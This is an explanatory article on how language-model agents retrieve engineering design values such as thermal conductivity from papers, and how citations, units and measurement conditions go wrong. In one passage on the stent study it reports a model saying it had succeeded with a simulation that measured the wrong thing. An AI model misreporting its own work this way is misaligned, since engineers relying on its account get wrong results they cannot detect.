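# Using language-model agents to find engineering design values in published literature, and checking what they cite

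## From a design question to a cited number

A design value is a number that an engineering design depends on, such as the strength of an alloy, the rate constant of a reaction or the highest temperature an adhesive can withstand. Routine values come from codes, handbooks and in-house tests. Newer materials are often missing from codes and handbooks, and there may be no time for a test, so engineers look for measurements in published papers. Language-model agents, which are programs that search and read documents with little supervision, now do some of this work. They return a number with a citation, and some systems pass the number straight to a simulation or an automated laboratory.

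Aviation law uses "design value" more strictly. The US rule for large aircraft, in eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, requires manufacturers to run enough tests to set design values statistically. Where a single member carries the load, they need 95 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of the material is as strong as the design value or stronger. Where other members could take over the load, 90 percent of the material is enough. Manufacturers must also allow for temperature and moisture if these have a significant effect. One measurement from one paper doesn't meet these requirements, though it becomes a design value in the everyday sense when somebody designs with it.

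### Why the number is in a paper

*Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction* (Sundaram, Prusty and Batra, 2026) cites an estimate of about ten million publications on materials. Only a small fraction of what they contain has reached handbooks and curated databases. Experts compile those databases by hand, which makes them reliable but slow to grow.

Thermal conductivity, the ease with which heat flows through a material, shows why a handbook may not help. In power electronics, waste heat often has to cross a thin insulating layer, usually 50 to 150 micrometres thick, between a copper conductor and a metal plate. The layer is commonly epoxy, which conducts only about 0.2 watts per metre per kelvin (W/m·K), so manufacturers mix in particles that conduct heat but not electricity, such as boron nitride. Hutchinson and Moradi (2020), in *Thermal Conductivity and Cure Kinetics of Epoxy-Boron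 Nitride Composites*, give a typical range of 0.8 to 4.2 W/m·K for commercial products with filled layers, with a few at 7 or slightly more. They compared over a hundred reports on epoxy filled with boron nitride alone, because even this material has no single conductivity; the value varies with the amount of filler, the shape and size of its particles, any surface treatment and the mixing procedure.

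Manufacturers' datasheets fill some of the gap. *Polymer Composites Informatics for Flammability, Thermal, Mechanical and Electrical Property Predictions* (2024) used about 10,000 of them, covering some 5,000 commercial composites. It reports that datasheets generally describe the material less completely than research articles do, and some entries lacked the composition altogether.

A number from any source comes with *conditions*, the circumstances under which somebody measured it, and it may not hold outside them. Temperature is one condition. The best composite in *Optimization of Boron Nitride Sphere Loading in Epoxy* conducted 1.66 W/m·K at room temperature and 0.84 at 77 kelvin, about the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Direction can matter far more. *Anisotropic Thermal Properties of Electrically Insulating Thin Films and Sheets* (Sripada, Davis and colleagues, 2026) lists an aramid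 and boron nitride composite that conducts 5.6 W/m·K in the plane and 0.833 across it. Both figures are correct, but a designer who uses the wrong one can cause real damage.

### Memory, retrieval and agents

*LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a large language model as an AI system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to estimate which word or piece of a word comes next. If a user asks the model for the conductivity of a particular composite with its search tool switched off, it answers from memory, meaning from whatever training left in its parameters. The number may well be right, but the model hasn't looked it up in any document, and if the user asks for a source, the model generates the reference the same way it generated the number. *OpenScholar* (2024) found that GPT-4, an older model, fabricated citations in 78 to 90 percent of cases when asked to cite recent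 literature.

*Retrieval* means finding documents or passages and giving them to the model to read. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, as a language model connected to an external document collection. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that every major provider now offers this together with web search. Retrieval gives an engineer a passage to check, but the benefit is limited because a citation can appear next to a claim without supporting it. Ai2, the institute behind OpenScholar, complains in *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems still often cite irrelevant work or invent sources when users ask for evidence.

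An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search, code or a simulator. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) uses the term for a model that proposes the shape of a part, receives simulation results as text and proposes again. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce a searching agent to three actions: sending a query, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts; opening a page, which returns its text; and stopping to answer. Unlike a system that retrieves once and then answers, the agent can choose its next action after each result.

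A *deep research agent* plans its own searches, reads many sources and writes a report with citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes its loop as plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesise. *SearchArt* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell one. According to *Deep Research* (2025), these systems reason over many steps to produce a report, whereas ordinary retrieval gives a short answer after a single reasoning step.

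The extra steps are useful for design values. A search extract might contain only "1.66 W/m·K". An agent can open the paper, find the temperature in the methods section, follow a reference to an earlier measurement of the same composite and run code to convert the units. More steps also give the agent more chances to make mistakes, which can carry into later steps. Yu and colleagues describe agents that find too little evidence for some part of a report and fill the gap from the model's stored knowledge. A single report can therefore contain numbers from documents and numbers from memory, all in the same confident prose.

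### The chain of steps

Suppose a designer's *question* is what conductivity an epoxy with 40 percent boron nitride by weight has through the thickness of the layer at 100 °C. If the designer leaves out "through the thickness", the result may be the in-plane value even if every later step is done correctly.

The next steps are the *search*, on the web or in a scholarly index such as OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and the *selection* of which results to open. Two measures show how well these steps went: *recall* is the share of the relevant items that the agent found, and *precision* is the share of the items it returned that are relevant or correct. If ten papers report measurements of the composite, and the agent returns eight papers, including six of those ten, its recall is 60 percent and its precision is 75 percent. Both measures also apply to numbers that an agent extracts from papers.

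*Reading* has to cover the whole paper because, as Sundaram and colleagues point out, the composition, the processing and the measured property may be split between the methods, a table and a caption. *Extraction* then takes the number with its unit and conditions. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) describe how a human researcher does this by reading the full article, locating the measurements, recording the experimental context of each one and reconciling the units.

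Some of that context takes expertise to recover. Sripada and colleagues call the incomplete reporting of direction and thickness a persistent challenge in their field. The test method can help identify the direction. The laser flash technique heats one face of a sample and times the temperature rise on the opposite face, so unless the experimenters modified the technique, the result is for heat crossing the thickness. Laser flash measures diffusivity, which is how fast a temperature change spreads, and experimenters need the density and specific heat to calculate conductivity from it. A careful agent would check where those two values came from.

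*Conversion* puts values from different papers into the same unit. *Reconciliation* compares sources that disagree and settles on a value or a range. *Use* is when the number enters a calculation, a simulation or a robot's instructions. By then the number should have a *source record*, which is an entry with the quotation, its place in the source, the unit, the conditions, any conversion and the checks passed, and it should have passed a *release check*, the test that decides whether an automated step may use the value.

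### How the steps fail

Writers on the subject often use "hallucination" for several different faults in references, but these faults call for different checks.

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) explains that people miss these references because each field looks right by itself, with surnames from the right discipline and a familiar journal, even though no publication matches the combination.

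A *corrupted reference* is a reference to a real work with wrong details, such as its authors, year or identifier. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction, though some references fall between the two categories. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing-education papers, found 17 hybrids that joined a real title to wrong authors, a wrong venue or a wrong year. A reader can still find the work by its title, so "corrupted" seems the better label. Many other references that looked suspicious in that study were valid variants, database mismatches or probable human errors, so a wrong detail is weak evidence that a machine made the reference up.

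An *unsupported citation* is a reference to a real work that does not contain what the writer cites it for, even if the bibliographic details are correct.

The table sets these beside the other ways the chain can break, with invented examples for the conductivity question.

| Error | Where it usually enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed paper | Search | The agent looks for "boron nitride" and never finds the one paper on the designer's recipe, which has "white graphite" in its title. |
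| Fabricated reference | Selection | The agent credits 1.7 W/m·K to a plausible article that nobody ever wrote. |
| Corrupted reference | Selection | The agent names the right paper but attaches another paper's identifier, so the link opens an article on concrete. |
| Unsupported citation | Reading | The agent cites a real paper on how epoxy cures, which contains no conductivity measurement at all. |
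| Lost conditions | Extraction | The agent copies 5.6 W/m·K correctly and drops the words "in-plane". |
| Wrong unit | Conversion | The agent applies the factor for a foot-based unit to an inch-based value and turns 1.66 W/m·K into 19.9. |
| Bad source | Reconciliation | The agent prefers a datasheet with no filler content to a paper that documents its samples. |
| Premature use | Use | A simulation sizes the heat sink before anyone has compared the number with a second measurement. |

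### Why some errors are more dangerous

Dead links are easy to check. Rao and colleagues use an 83-line tool to sort them into stale links, which have an old copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and hallucinated links, which have no record there. A dead link may also be harmless, because the paper behind it can be real and the number right. Searching for the title usually exposes a fabricated reference. Catching an unsupported citation takes more work, because a person or a program has to read the paper.

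Lost conditions can survive all of this. Take the 5.6 W/m·K from the table. The paper exists, the link works, the passage contains the number and the unit is correct. The value even falls inside the range of commercial products. Now suppose that 10 watts per square centimetre cross a layer of this material 100 micrometres thick. The temperature drop across the layer is

ΔT = q · t / k

where q is the heat flow per unit area, t the thickness and k the conductivity. With the in-plane figure of 5.6, the drop comes to 1.8 degrees. With the correct figure of 0.833 it is 12 degrees. The device runs about ten degrees hotter than the simulation predicted, and by a rule of thumb that Hutchinson and Moradi quote, every ten degrees doubles an electronic device's failure rate. The rule is crude, but it gives a sense of what two missing words can cost.

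Current models also seem to make this kind of error. Romanov and colleagues had seven leading models extract binding measurements for a heart-muscle protein. The models got the numbers right about 99 percent of the time, but correctly identified the form of the protein in the sample only 81 percent of the time. Biochemistry is very different from filled epoxy, but both tasks require matching a number to the right sample.

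Whether a comparison exposes a unit error depends on which values are used for the comparison. In the conversion tables of NIST, the US standards institute, one British thermal unit *inch* per hour per square foot per degree Fahrenheit equals 0.1442 W/m·K. With *foot* in place of inch, it equals 1.7307, so using the foot factor for a value in inch units multiplies the answer by twelve. The 19.9 W/m·K in the table would stand out against commercial products, which reach about 7.5 at best, but it might not stand out against the research literature, where Sripada and colleagues list a boron nitride composite at around 19 W/m·K through the thickness.

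Sundaram and colleagues argue that low precision is probably worse than low recall, since wrong entries in a database go unnoticed until someone verifies them independently. That seems right for a database of thousands of values, but it is less clear for a single design value. A reviewer could check a wrong number against its source, but would have nothing to check if the search missed a paper. If that paper was the only one to measure the composite at 100 °C, the designer goes ahead with a room-temperature value whose citations are all correct.

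## What agents have designed from published literature

Agents have taken formulas, settings and dimensions from papers and used them to design amplifiers, set up simulations and propose changes to particle detectors. In most of these systems, a person chooses and uploads the paper, so they are poor evidence of how well agents search. They do show what happens to a value after someone finds it, and whether a later test would expose a wrong one.

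### Formulas as a starting point

In *AmpAgent*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to design multi-stage amplifiers. These circuits chain several amplifying stages to get high gain from a low supply voltage. They are hard to design because the combined stages can become unstable and oscillate.

AmpAgent divides the work between three agents. A literature agent receives a paper about the amplifier and extracts its key formulas, such as the transfer function, which describes how the output responds to the input at each frequency. These formulas are often scattered across a paper. Plain retrieval missed some and returned irrelevant text, so Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that specify what the design needs. A mathematics agent then combines the formulas with the user's requirements, such as a bandwidth of 10 MHz, and writes Python code to calculate a target for each stage of the amplifier.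 A sizing agent estimates the transistor dimensions, runs a circuit simulator and gives its estimates to a conventional optimiser as starting values. It repeats these steps until every stage meets its target, and the optimiser then tunes the whole circuit.

People still had to convert the circuit diagrams by hand into netlists, which are text files that list the components and their connections. When Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for this step, it got both the components and the connections wrong. Newer models may need less help.

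AmpAgent designed seven types of amplifier and succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the type. Conventional optimisers needed 1.32 to 4 times as many iterations. For the amplifier with the largest load, all three optimiser set-ups failed to reach a solution within the limit of 100 iterations, while AmpAgent succeeded in 96 percent of runs. It's hard to say how much of this advantage came from the literature, since the comparison measures the combined effect of the formulas, the division into stages and the sizing agent.

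Liu and colleagues also report that the new designs beat the published ones by factors of 1.63 to 27.25 on a common measure, bandwidth times load divided by supply current. The 27-fold gain is over a circuit from 1997, and a newer manufacturing process may explain part of it. All the new figures come from simulations rather than finished chips.

Phase margin measures how far an amplifier is from oscillating. Before the final tuning, one of the seven designs had a phase margin of 1.2 degrees and another had 32.5, when the requirement was at least 60. The simulator exposed the problem, and the optimiser brought both up to the requirement. A misread formula would probably also produce a poor starting point, and the finished amplifier could then be fine even though nobody had noticed the misreading.

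### Settings for a simulation

A cosmology paper may supply most of the settings needed to repeat a simulation. In *SIMAGENTS*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one agent reads the paper and another reads the software manual. The agents exchange drafts of the settings file, and two rounds of discussion worked best. Each paper costs about 25 cents and takes about two minutes, compared with hours or days for a researcher.

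On 41 published simulations, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 98.67 percent. Because each simulation has many settings, an average of 0.46 wrong values per simulation still remained. A single agent with both documents made about twice as many such errors. Both setups used GPT-4, so a current model might do better.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the simulation box should have been 100 megaparsecs per side (in units scaled by the Hubble constant), but the software and the paper used different unit conventions. If the 100 is read as kiloparsecs, each side is a thousand times too short and the volume is a billion times too small, but the simulation still runs. Zhang and colleagues found that wrong values often pass sanity checks unnoticed at this stage, while parameters that the model invents are easier to filter out. A density plot reveals the wrong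 box because the structures look completely different, but a matter density that is off by a few percent would be much harder to spot.

Hill and Ryoo (2026), in *GRACE*, went further and asked an agent to improve the experiment that a paper describes. GRACE extracts the design of a particle detector, builds a simplified simulation of it and tests modifications. In the two tests that started from papers, they instructed the agent to use the design specifications and ignore the published performance. This separation is useful because an agent with access to the measured performance could adjust its simulation to match.

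The separation also removed the most useful check. One test used DarkSide-50, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle deposits energy in it. The real detector has 38 light sensors and registers about 8,000 photoelectrons per megaelectronvolt (MeV) of energy. GRACE's baseline had about twice as many sensors (75) but registered less than a fifth as many photoelectrons per MeV (1,479). For ProtoDUNE, a prototype neutrino detector, the simulated figure was too high, at 652.6 photoelectrons per MeV compared with 1.9 for one of the technologies in the real detector.

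Hill and Ryoo note that the ProtoDUNE simulation was idealised and should count as an upper bound. That may explain some of the excess light, but it can't explain the shortfall for DarkSide-50. Both baselines had exactly 75 sensors, which looks more like a default than a number from either paper. GRACE checks its results against textbook physics, for example that a detector doesn't register more photons than the argon produced. A simulation of the wrong detector can still pass that check.

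GRACE recommended more sensors in both cases, and Hill and Ryoo point out that the real upgrades also increased coverage. This agreement is weak evidence that the simulations were right, because more sensors collect more light in almost any detector. For engineering work, it would make more sense to withhold the published performance until the baseline simulation has finished, then compare the two.

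### What retrieval adds

None of these experiments measures how much retrieval contributes on its own. Molinari, Felten and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *EngiAI*, using a benchmark for design agents. Their system coordinates seven agents, which optimise the shapes of parts, retrieve documents, run jobs on a computing cluster and control a 3D printer. In the parameter-selection part of the benchmark, scores were about 1.0 with retrieval and close to zero without it.

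Such a clean result mostly shows that the test works, since models couldn't pass it from memory or by guessing. It doesn't show that retrieval will find the right number in the open literature. *Benchmark for Structured Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Perovskite Photovoltaics* (2026) reports weaker results on questions about papers on a family of solar-cell materials. Models answered 1.6 to 6.5 percent correctly without retrieval and 9.7 to 22.7 percent with standard passage retrieval. The scoring is strict, since a looked-up number generally has to be within 1 percent, and some questions require an exact count or a complete list of papers. Another of the six systems compared got about half of the questions right, so the retrieval method matters a great deal.

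Some design agents use more settled sources instead of research papers. The agent in *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) retrieves from handbooks, standards and past designs to produce its first concepts. *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization via an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (2026) describes an agent that uses motor textbooks, and compares the same model's answers to questions about motors with and without those textbooks. This is a sensible test of the answers, but improving them may not improve the motor design.

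Search can even make an agent's answers worse if the source is poor. In August 2025, Ying, Grandi and colleagues from Autodesk and Carnegie Mellon University presented *Evaluating the Role of Model Size in Agentic AI*. Their agent rated from 0 to 10 how well nine materials, such as steel, glass and composites, suited sixteen design cases, such as a lightweight spacecraft component. Its only search tool returned Wikipedia summaries. The researchers compared the scores from the agent, and from models without search, with those of 138 people experienced in material selection.

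The agent ranked second of five methods on average z-score but last on mean absolute error. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a rating lies above or below the experts' average. Errors in opposite directions cancel when z-scores are averaged, so if the experts' average is 6, ratings of 2 and 10 give an average z-score of zero, although each is off by 4. Mean absolute error seems the better guide for someone who has to choose one material.

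The experiment used Qwen 2.5 models, which are now old, and one model size failed so often that the researchers discarded 94 percent of its answers. Many searches copied the examples in the instructions, and some returned irrelevant results. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a current agent with access to journals would perform. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, not with physical tests. If the experts share a mistaken belief about a material, an agent that repeats it gets a good score.

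### A redesign without a literature search

By contrast, GPT-6 Astra had no network access when it worked on the magnesium stent in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, and relied on what it already knew. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. Magnesium stents dissolve in the body over time, but the metal tolerates little strain, and strain concentrates in the bends as the stent expands. The task was to reduce that strain without using more metal, narrowing the inside of the stent, or letting the stent shorten noticeably more.

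The model could change about 1,650 values in the design and was allowed 15 simulations, including one of the original stent. It lowered the strain measure by 32 percent. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered it by 10 percent from the same starting point with the same number of simulations, though an expert might have got a larger reduction from Tosca with a different set-up.

A separate experiment suggests that the first idea came from the model's prior knowledge of how such parts behave. After seeing the original stent's results once, the model proposed struts of uniform width, which lowered the strain measure by 7.5 percent. Without the results for individual bends, it proposed the same kind of change, about half as large. When the researchers kept the numbers but removed all mention of the physics, the model made an unrelated change that brought no improvement.

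The model's prior knowledge was sometimes wrong. In the first round of the main run, it predicted that wider bend tips and shorter legs would lower the strain measure from 0.160 to 0.148, but in simulation the measure rose to 0.167. A second proposal, with longer legs, reduced the strain but left the stent too narrow inside. A third, which reshaped the edges of the bends, lowered the measure by 24 percent, and the model developed that one further.

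A person wrote the simulation set-up, including how the metal behaves. The stress-strain curve came from one published tensile test of a magnesium alloy. The researchers chose that alloy because its test data were public and a standard material model could represent it. Every design in the run depended on this curve, but the run could not test whether the curve was right for a real stent.

The researchers did not let the agent set up the simulation because models sometimes get this wrong. When they asked six models to set up a simulation of a simple bar under tension, five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of its nine sessions. In three others, it reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as a bar with no pulling force.

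As an independent check, the researchers tested an earlier design by the same model in a more detailed simulation of the whole deployment. The design reduced the strain measure by 14 percent in this simulation, compared with 25 percent in the simpler one. The detailed simulation used data for a different alloy and added crimping and damage, so the smaller gain can't be attributed to the tensile curve alone. The design still improved on the original, which is reassuring, although nobody built the stent.

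### Values a simulation tests and values it assumes

A simulation calculates a result from two kinds of number:

y = f(x, p)

Here x is the proposed design, such as the width of a strut, p is the simulation's fixed inputs, such as the strength of the metal, and y is the result that the engineer compares with the requirement. If an agent takes a bad value for x from a paper, y will usually be poor, and the engineer or the optimiser can change x. But if the bad value is in p, the simulation calculates y for a material or situation that doesn't exist, and y may look excellent.

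| Value | Role in the simulation | Likely effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Target for an amplifier stage | Tested | The amplifier misses its requirement, and the optimiser adjusts it. |
| Width of a stent's bend tips | Tested | The strain rises, and the agent tries another shape. |
| Size of a cosmological box | Assumed | The simulation runs, but of the wrong volume. |
| Number of sensors in a detector's baseline | Assumed | The agent measures every improvement from the wrong starting point. |
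| Stress-strain curve of a magnesium alloy | Assumed | The strains are wrong for every design, and a worse design may come out ahead. |

Most of the design values that engineers look up in papers belong to p. The boron nitride composite, with a thermal conductivity of 5.6 W/m·K in the plane and 0.833 across it, is again an example. Suppose an agent has to make the layer as thick as possible, for better electrical insulation, while keeping the temperature drop within 2 degrees at 10 watts per square centimetre. If it uses the in-plane figure, it chooses 112 micrometres, which is well inside the usual range for such layers, and the simulation gives a drop of 2 degrees. The real drop would be about 13 degrees. With the correct figure, 0.833, the limit is 17 micrometres, which is thinner than these layers usually are, and the designer would probably look for another material.

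Measuring the finished layer would reveal the error, but running more simulations with the same conductivity would not. A laboratory that makes and tests its own samples might also catch it, as might a model calibrated against real equipment. Before trying any of these, the designer can repeat the calculation with other published values for the same material. If the permitted thickness varies between 17 and 112 micrometres, the design depends on which conductivity is used, and someone should check the paper to see which direction its value refers to.

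## Specifying the value and choosing the kind of source

A written specification settles details, such as which direction a conductivity applies to, before the search starts. A reviewer can later compare the answer with it.

### What to write down

A property's name may not be enough to define it. In a guide to evaluating materials data, NIST calls hardness a "procedural" property because the result depends on the test method as well as the material. Vickers and Knoop tests both press a hard tip into the surface and divide the force by the area of the dent. But the tips have different shapes, and Vickers uses the dent's actual surface area while Knoop uses its projected area, so the results are different quantities. NIST puts fracture toughness, creep and bending strength in the same category. The test method has to be included in a request for any of these properties.

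The next step is to specify the conditions under which the value must apply. In its materials standard for spacecraft, NASA (2021) requires a metal part to match the handbook entry in alloy, heat treatment, product specification, form (such as plate, bar or forging) and thickness. Thickness matters because it affects how heat moves through the metal during treatment and how much the metal is worked. NASA also warns that room-temperature values are usually wrong for hot environments.

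The required accuracy depends on the calculation. For the 100-micrometre layer in the earlier heat-flow example, the temperature drop in degrees is 10 divided by the conductivity in W/m·K. If the design can tolerate a drop of 8 degrees, the layer needs a conductivity of at least 1.25 W/m·K. A published value of 3 would show that the layer is adequate even if it were 50 percent too high, but a value of 1.3 would have to be accurate to within about 4 percent.

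The designer should also say whether the calculation needs an average or a conservative bound, and whether that bound is upper or lower. Low conductivity is the conservative assumption when heat has to escape through a layer, and high conductivity is conservative when the layer is there to keep heat in. For structures, NASA allows engineers to use typical fracture toughness when they assess an assumed crack, but requires a bounding fatigue curve for critical rocket engine parts.

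Finally, the specification should list what makes a source inadmissible. It's better to write the list before the search, because people are tempted to waive a rule for a number that suits the design.

| Item | Vague request | Repaired request |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "Conductivity" | Thermal conductivity through the thickness of the layer |
| Material | "Boron nitride epoxy" | Cured epoxy with 40 percent boron nitride by weight, with particle shape and size stated |
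| Unit | None | W/m·K |
| Conditions | None | Measured at 100 °C, or at temperatures on both sides of it |
| Accuracy | "Accurate" | Good enough to show whether the value is above 1.25 |
| Average or bound | None | Average and spread, because the design will use the low end |
| Inadmissible | "Unreliable sources" | Any source that omits the direction, the filler content or the test method |
| If nothing qualifies | None | Return "not found" with the nearest misses |

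The agent has to keep referring to this specification as it searches. *Skill-Contracted Agents for Evidence-Aware Materials Literature Analysis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the user's question into search terms but stores the original beside them. After each search, the agent checks whether the evidence matches the question on material, property, processing condition and focus, and searches again if any of these is missing. In a blind comparison, experts rated the system's answers well above those of a conventional retrieval system that used the same model and documents. Most of the 40 test questions called for explanations, so the result is only indirect evidence that the method would help an agent find numerical values.

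### What A-basis and B-basis mean

Engineers have an exact definition of a conservative bound for the strength of aircraft metals. Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024) describes the handbook of that name, which covers more than 400 material specifications. The handbook mainly contains *allowables*, which are strengths supported by a statistical analysis of many tests.

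A *B-basis* value is one that at least 90 percent of the material should equal or exceed, with 95 percent confidence. The confidence figure allows for luck in the choice of specimens. If engineers repeated the whole test programme many times, about 95 percent of the resulting values would be low enough for at least 90 percent of the material to equal or exceed them. The calculation for an *A-basis* value is the same but uses 99 percent of the material, and the handbook prints either that result or the minimum in the purchasing specification, whichever is lower. The US rule for large aircraft uses the same two levels of assurance. Like that rule, NASA restricts B-basis values to structures in which other members can safely take over the load.

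The number of tests follows from the definition. Suppose the statisticians assume nothing about how the strengths are distributed and use the weakest specimen as the bound. The bound is too high only if every specimen happens to come from the strongest 99 percent of the material. With n specimens, the chance of this is 0.99ⁿ, and it has to be 5 percent or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 299

*Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties* (Rubadue, 2015) gives the same minimum of 299 tests for this method. If the strengths fit a suitable distribution curve, 100 tests are enough, but they must cover ten heats (separate melts of the metal) and ten lots.

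A mean from a paper can't replace either value. If an alloy's strengths are normally distributed with a mean of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20, half of the material is weaker than 500, and 1 percent is weaker than about 453. An engineer who estimates the mean and standard deviation from only a few specimens has to set the bound lower still. The specimens in a paper may also come from a single batch, and Rubadue notes that differences between producers are often significant. Testing even a hundred specimens from one plate wouldn't measure those differences.

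An allowable may need further adjustment before use. A draft policy from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, reserves "design value" for a number that represents the finished part, after any correction for holes, notches, surface finish, temperature and moisture. NASA notes that engineers commonly use "allowable" and "design value" interchangeably. An agent that collects "design values" from documents that define the term differently could therefore mix corrected and uncorrected numbers.

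Many properties have no A-basis or B-basis value. According to Rubadue, the handbook gives only typical values for stiffness and physical properties. A designer who needs a cautious figure for one of these has to get it another way, such as by calculating a lower bound from several measurements.

### What each kind of source can justify

The table ranks the usual sources by how much a designer can rely on them. It draws on NASA's rules and the NIST guide, which sorts data into seven levels: certified, validated, qualified, commercial, typical, research and unevaluated.

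| Source | What it can justify | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Code or standard | The choice of basis, test method and handbook | It may contain no property values itself |
| Certified allowables | A strength in a structural calculation | The material, form and treatment must match |
| Evaluated reference database | A property of a well-identified material | Levels differ from entry to entry |
| Peer-reviewed measurement | A value for material like the tested sample | The sample may represent only one batch |
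| Manufacturer's data | A choice between products and a first estimate | Descriptions of the test conditions are often brief |
| Review | A range, a trend and leads to the original papers | A typical value may not suit a particular material |
| Preprint | An early indication | It may not have had independent review |

The order is a default, and a lower-ranked source can be better for a particular question. For example, a manufacturer's figure for the exact product may be more useful than a careful measurement of a different mixture. NIST also advises against rejecting data without cause, since measurements are expensive.

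The word "certified" can mislead because a NIST-certified value applies to a specific batch of a reference material, which laboratories use to calibrate their instruments. The value is very accurate for that batch but may not be accurate for the metal in a supplier's warehouse.

Even a respected publisher's values can differ in reliability. Entries in NIST's *Property Data Summaries* may be validated, evaluated or merely typical, and NIST cautions that typical values are not necessarily appropriate for any particular material. If an agent cites only "NIST", the designer can't tell which kind of value it found.

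Peer review adds some assurance. Under the NIST procedure, a value from a peer-reviewed paper counts as qualified if the paper describes the material and method well enough and nothing else known about the material conflicts with the value. But NIST concedes that outsiders usually don't know what the reviewer checked. NIST also says researchers often repeat manufacturers' figures in their papers without assessing them, so if an agent finds the same number in a datasheet and a journal, both may be reporting the same measurement.

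Handbook values also have restrictions. NASA accepts published strengths from the Composite Materials Handbook, CMH-17, only if each production facility shows that its own process reproduces them. This makes sense because a composite gets much of its strength while the part is being made. The FAA draft calls for the latest MMPDS edition for new designs, but generally lets existing products keep older values if there is no known safety problem with them.

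### The source record

Engineers already keep records of this kind for simulations. In the latest revision of its standard for models and simulations, NASA (2024) requires recording units and the data used in development, which it previously only recommended. The source record for a number from a paper needs the fields below. The example is invented.

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
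| Quotation | The words or table cells that contain the number | "Through-plane conductivity, 100 °C: 9.2" |
| Place in the source | Document, edition or version, page and table | Published version, page 6, second table, row 4 |
| Unit | The unit as printed | Btu·in/(h·ft²·°F) |
| Conditions | Material state, temperature, direction and test method | 40 percent boron nitride by weight, cured, 100 °C, through the thickness, laser flash |
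| Statistic | Average or bound, number of samples and spread | Average of five samples from one batch, ±8 percent |
| Conversion | The factor and the result | × 0.1442 = 1.33 W/m·K |
| Derivation | How the final number came from the source | Computed (unit conversion only) |
| Checks passed | Each check, with who or what performed it | Document exists; a person compared the quotation with the table |

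The completed record shows that this value doesn't meet the specification. 1.33 W/m·K is above 1.25, but 8 percent less is 1.22, which is below it. If the agent had returned only "1.33 W/m·K" and a link, the reader wouldn't have seen the problem.

A material's state is especially easy to lose track of. *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature* (2025) analysed 40 property errors made by its source-tracked extraction system. Of these, 62.5 percent were confusions, mostly a property assigned to the wrong material. In one case, the model assigned an alloy's hardness before ageing (a heat treatment that strengthens it) to a partly aged sample.

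The derivation field borrows its vocabulary from He (2026), in *VISA*, a format for describing simulations of many interacting individuals, such as competing vendors. (The field calls these individuals "agents", but they need not involve language models.) He sorts the inputs to such a simulation by how the modeller obtained them:

- *Direct*: the modeller copies the value from the recorded source without any processing. A paper prints 1.33 W/m·K at 100 °C, and the engineer uses it.
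- *Estimated*: the modeller infers the value statistically. The engineer fits a line through measurements at 25, 75 and 125 °C and takes the value at 100.
- *Computed*: the modeller applies a formula or procedure to known quantities. The engineer multiplies a published diffusivity by the density and specific heat.
- *Assumed*: the modeller fixes the value by judgement, convention or general reference to the literature, without taking it from the recorded data. The engineer enters 1.3 because similar composites conduct about that much.

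The last category, assumed values, is useful for catching numbers that look better supported than they are. "A typical value from the literature" sounds like a measurement, but it counts as assumed under He's scheme if nobody can point to the recorded source. One of He's consistency rules also requires every reference to empirical data to lead to an entry in the table of sources, and software can check this.

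The vocabulary covers only the last step, from the source to the simulation. If a paper's conductivity was calculated from a density found elsewhere, an engineer who copies the result would still label it "direct". The conditions field should therefore record what was measured in the paper. Complete records also don't guarantee a usable model. A simulation of an aged-care facility documented in this format passed all nineteen consistency rules, but it couldn't be reproduced because data were missing and it relied on a proprietary software library.

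### When the answer has to come from somewhere else

Some questions have no answer in the literature. According to the FAA draft, the strength of 3D-printed metals can vary between factories and even between two machines of the same model. The second volume of Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2025) covers such materials, but so far it contains only the framework for generating and analysing data, with no material properties. One test programme aims, among other things, to produce allowables for one titanium alloy on one model of printer (Wichita State University, 2025). Even after the handbook publishes such values, manufacturers will generally have to test their own material to show that it is equivalent. The designer of a printed titanium bracket can use papers to plan those tests, but will still need the test results.

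For structural bolts, the supplier is the right source. NASA doesn't allow designers to apply the handbook strength of bar stock to a bolt, because forming the head, rolling the thread and heat treating the metal all change its strength. Instead, NASA uses the minimum loads in the bolt's own part or purchasing specification, which suppliers verify by testing each lot. Where a design needs more strength than the statistical values permit, the eCFR allows manufacturers to use a higher value if they test a specimen of each individual item before use.

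NASA also requires engineers to derive missing values by the methods in MMPDS or CMH-17 and to make a report of the derivation available for review. Where that is impractical, as it can be in extreme environments, they must propose and justify another approach. The rules may be looser outside aerospace, but the same reasoning applies to the epoxy layer. Its conductivity depends on the mixing procedure, so a company that mixes its own epoxy will probably have to measure a sample.

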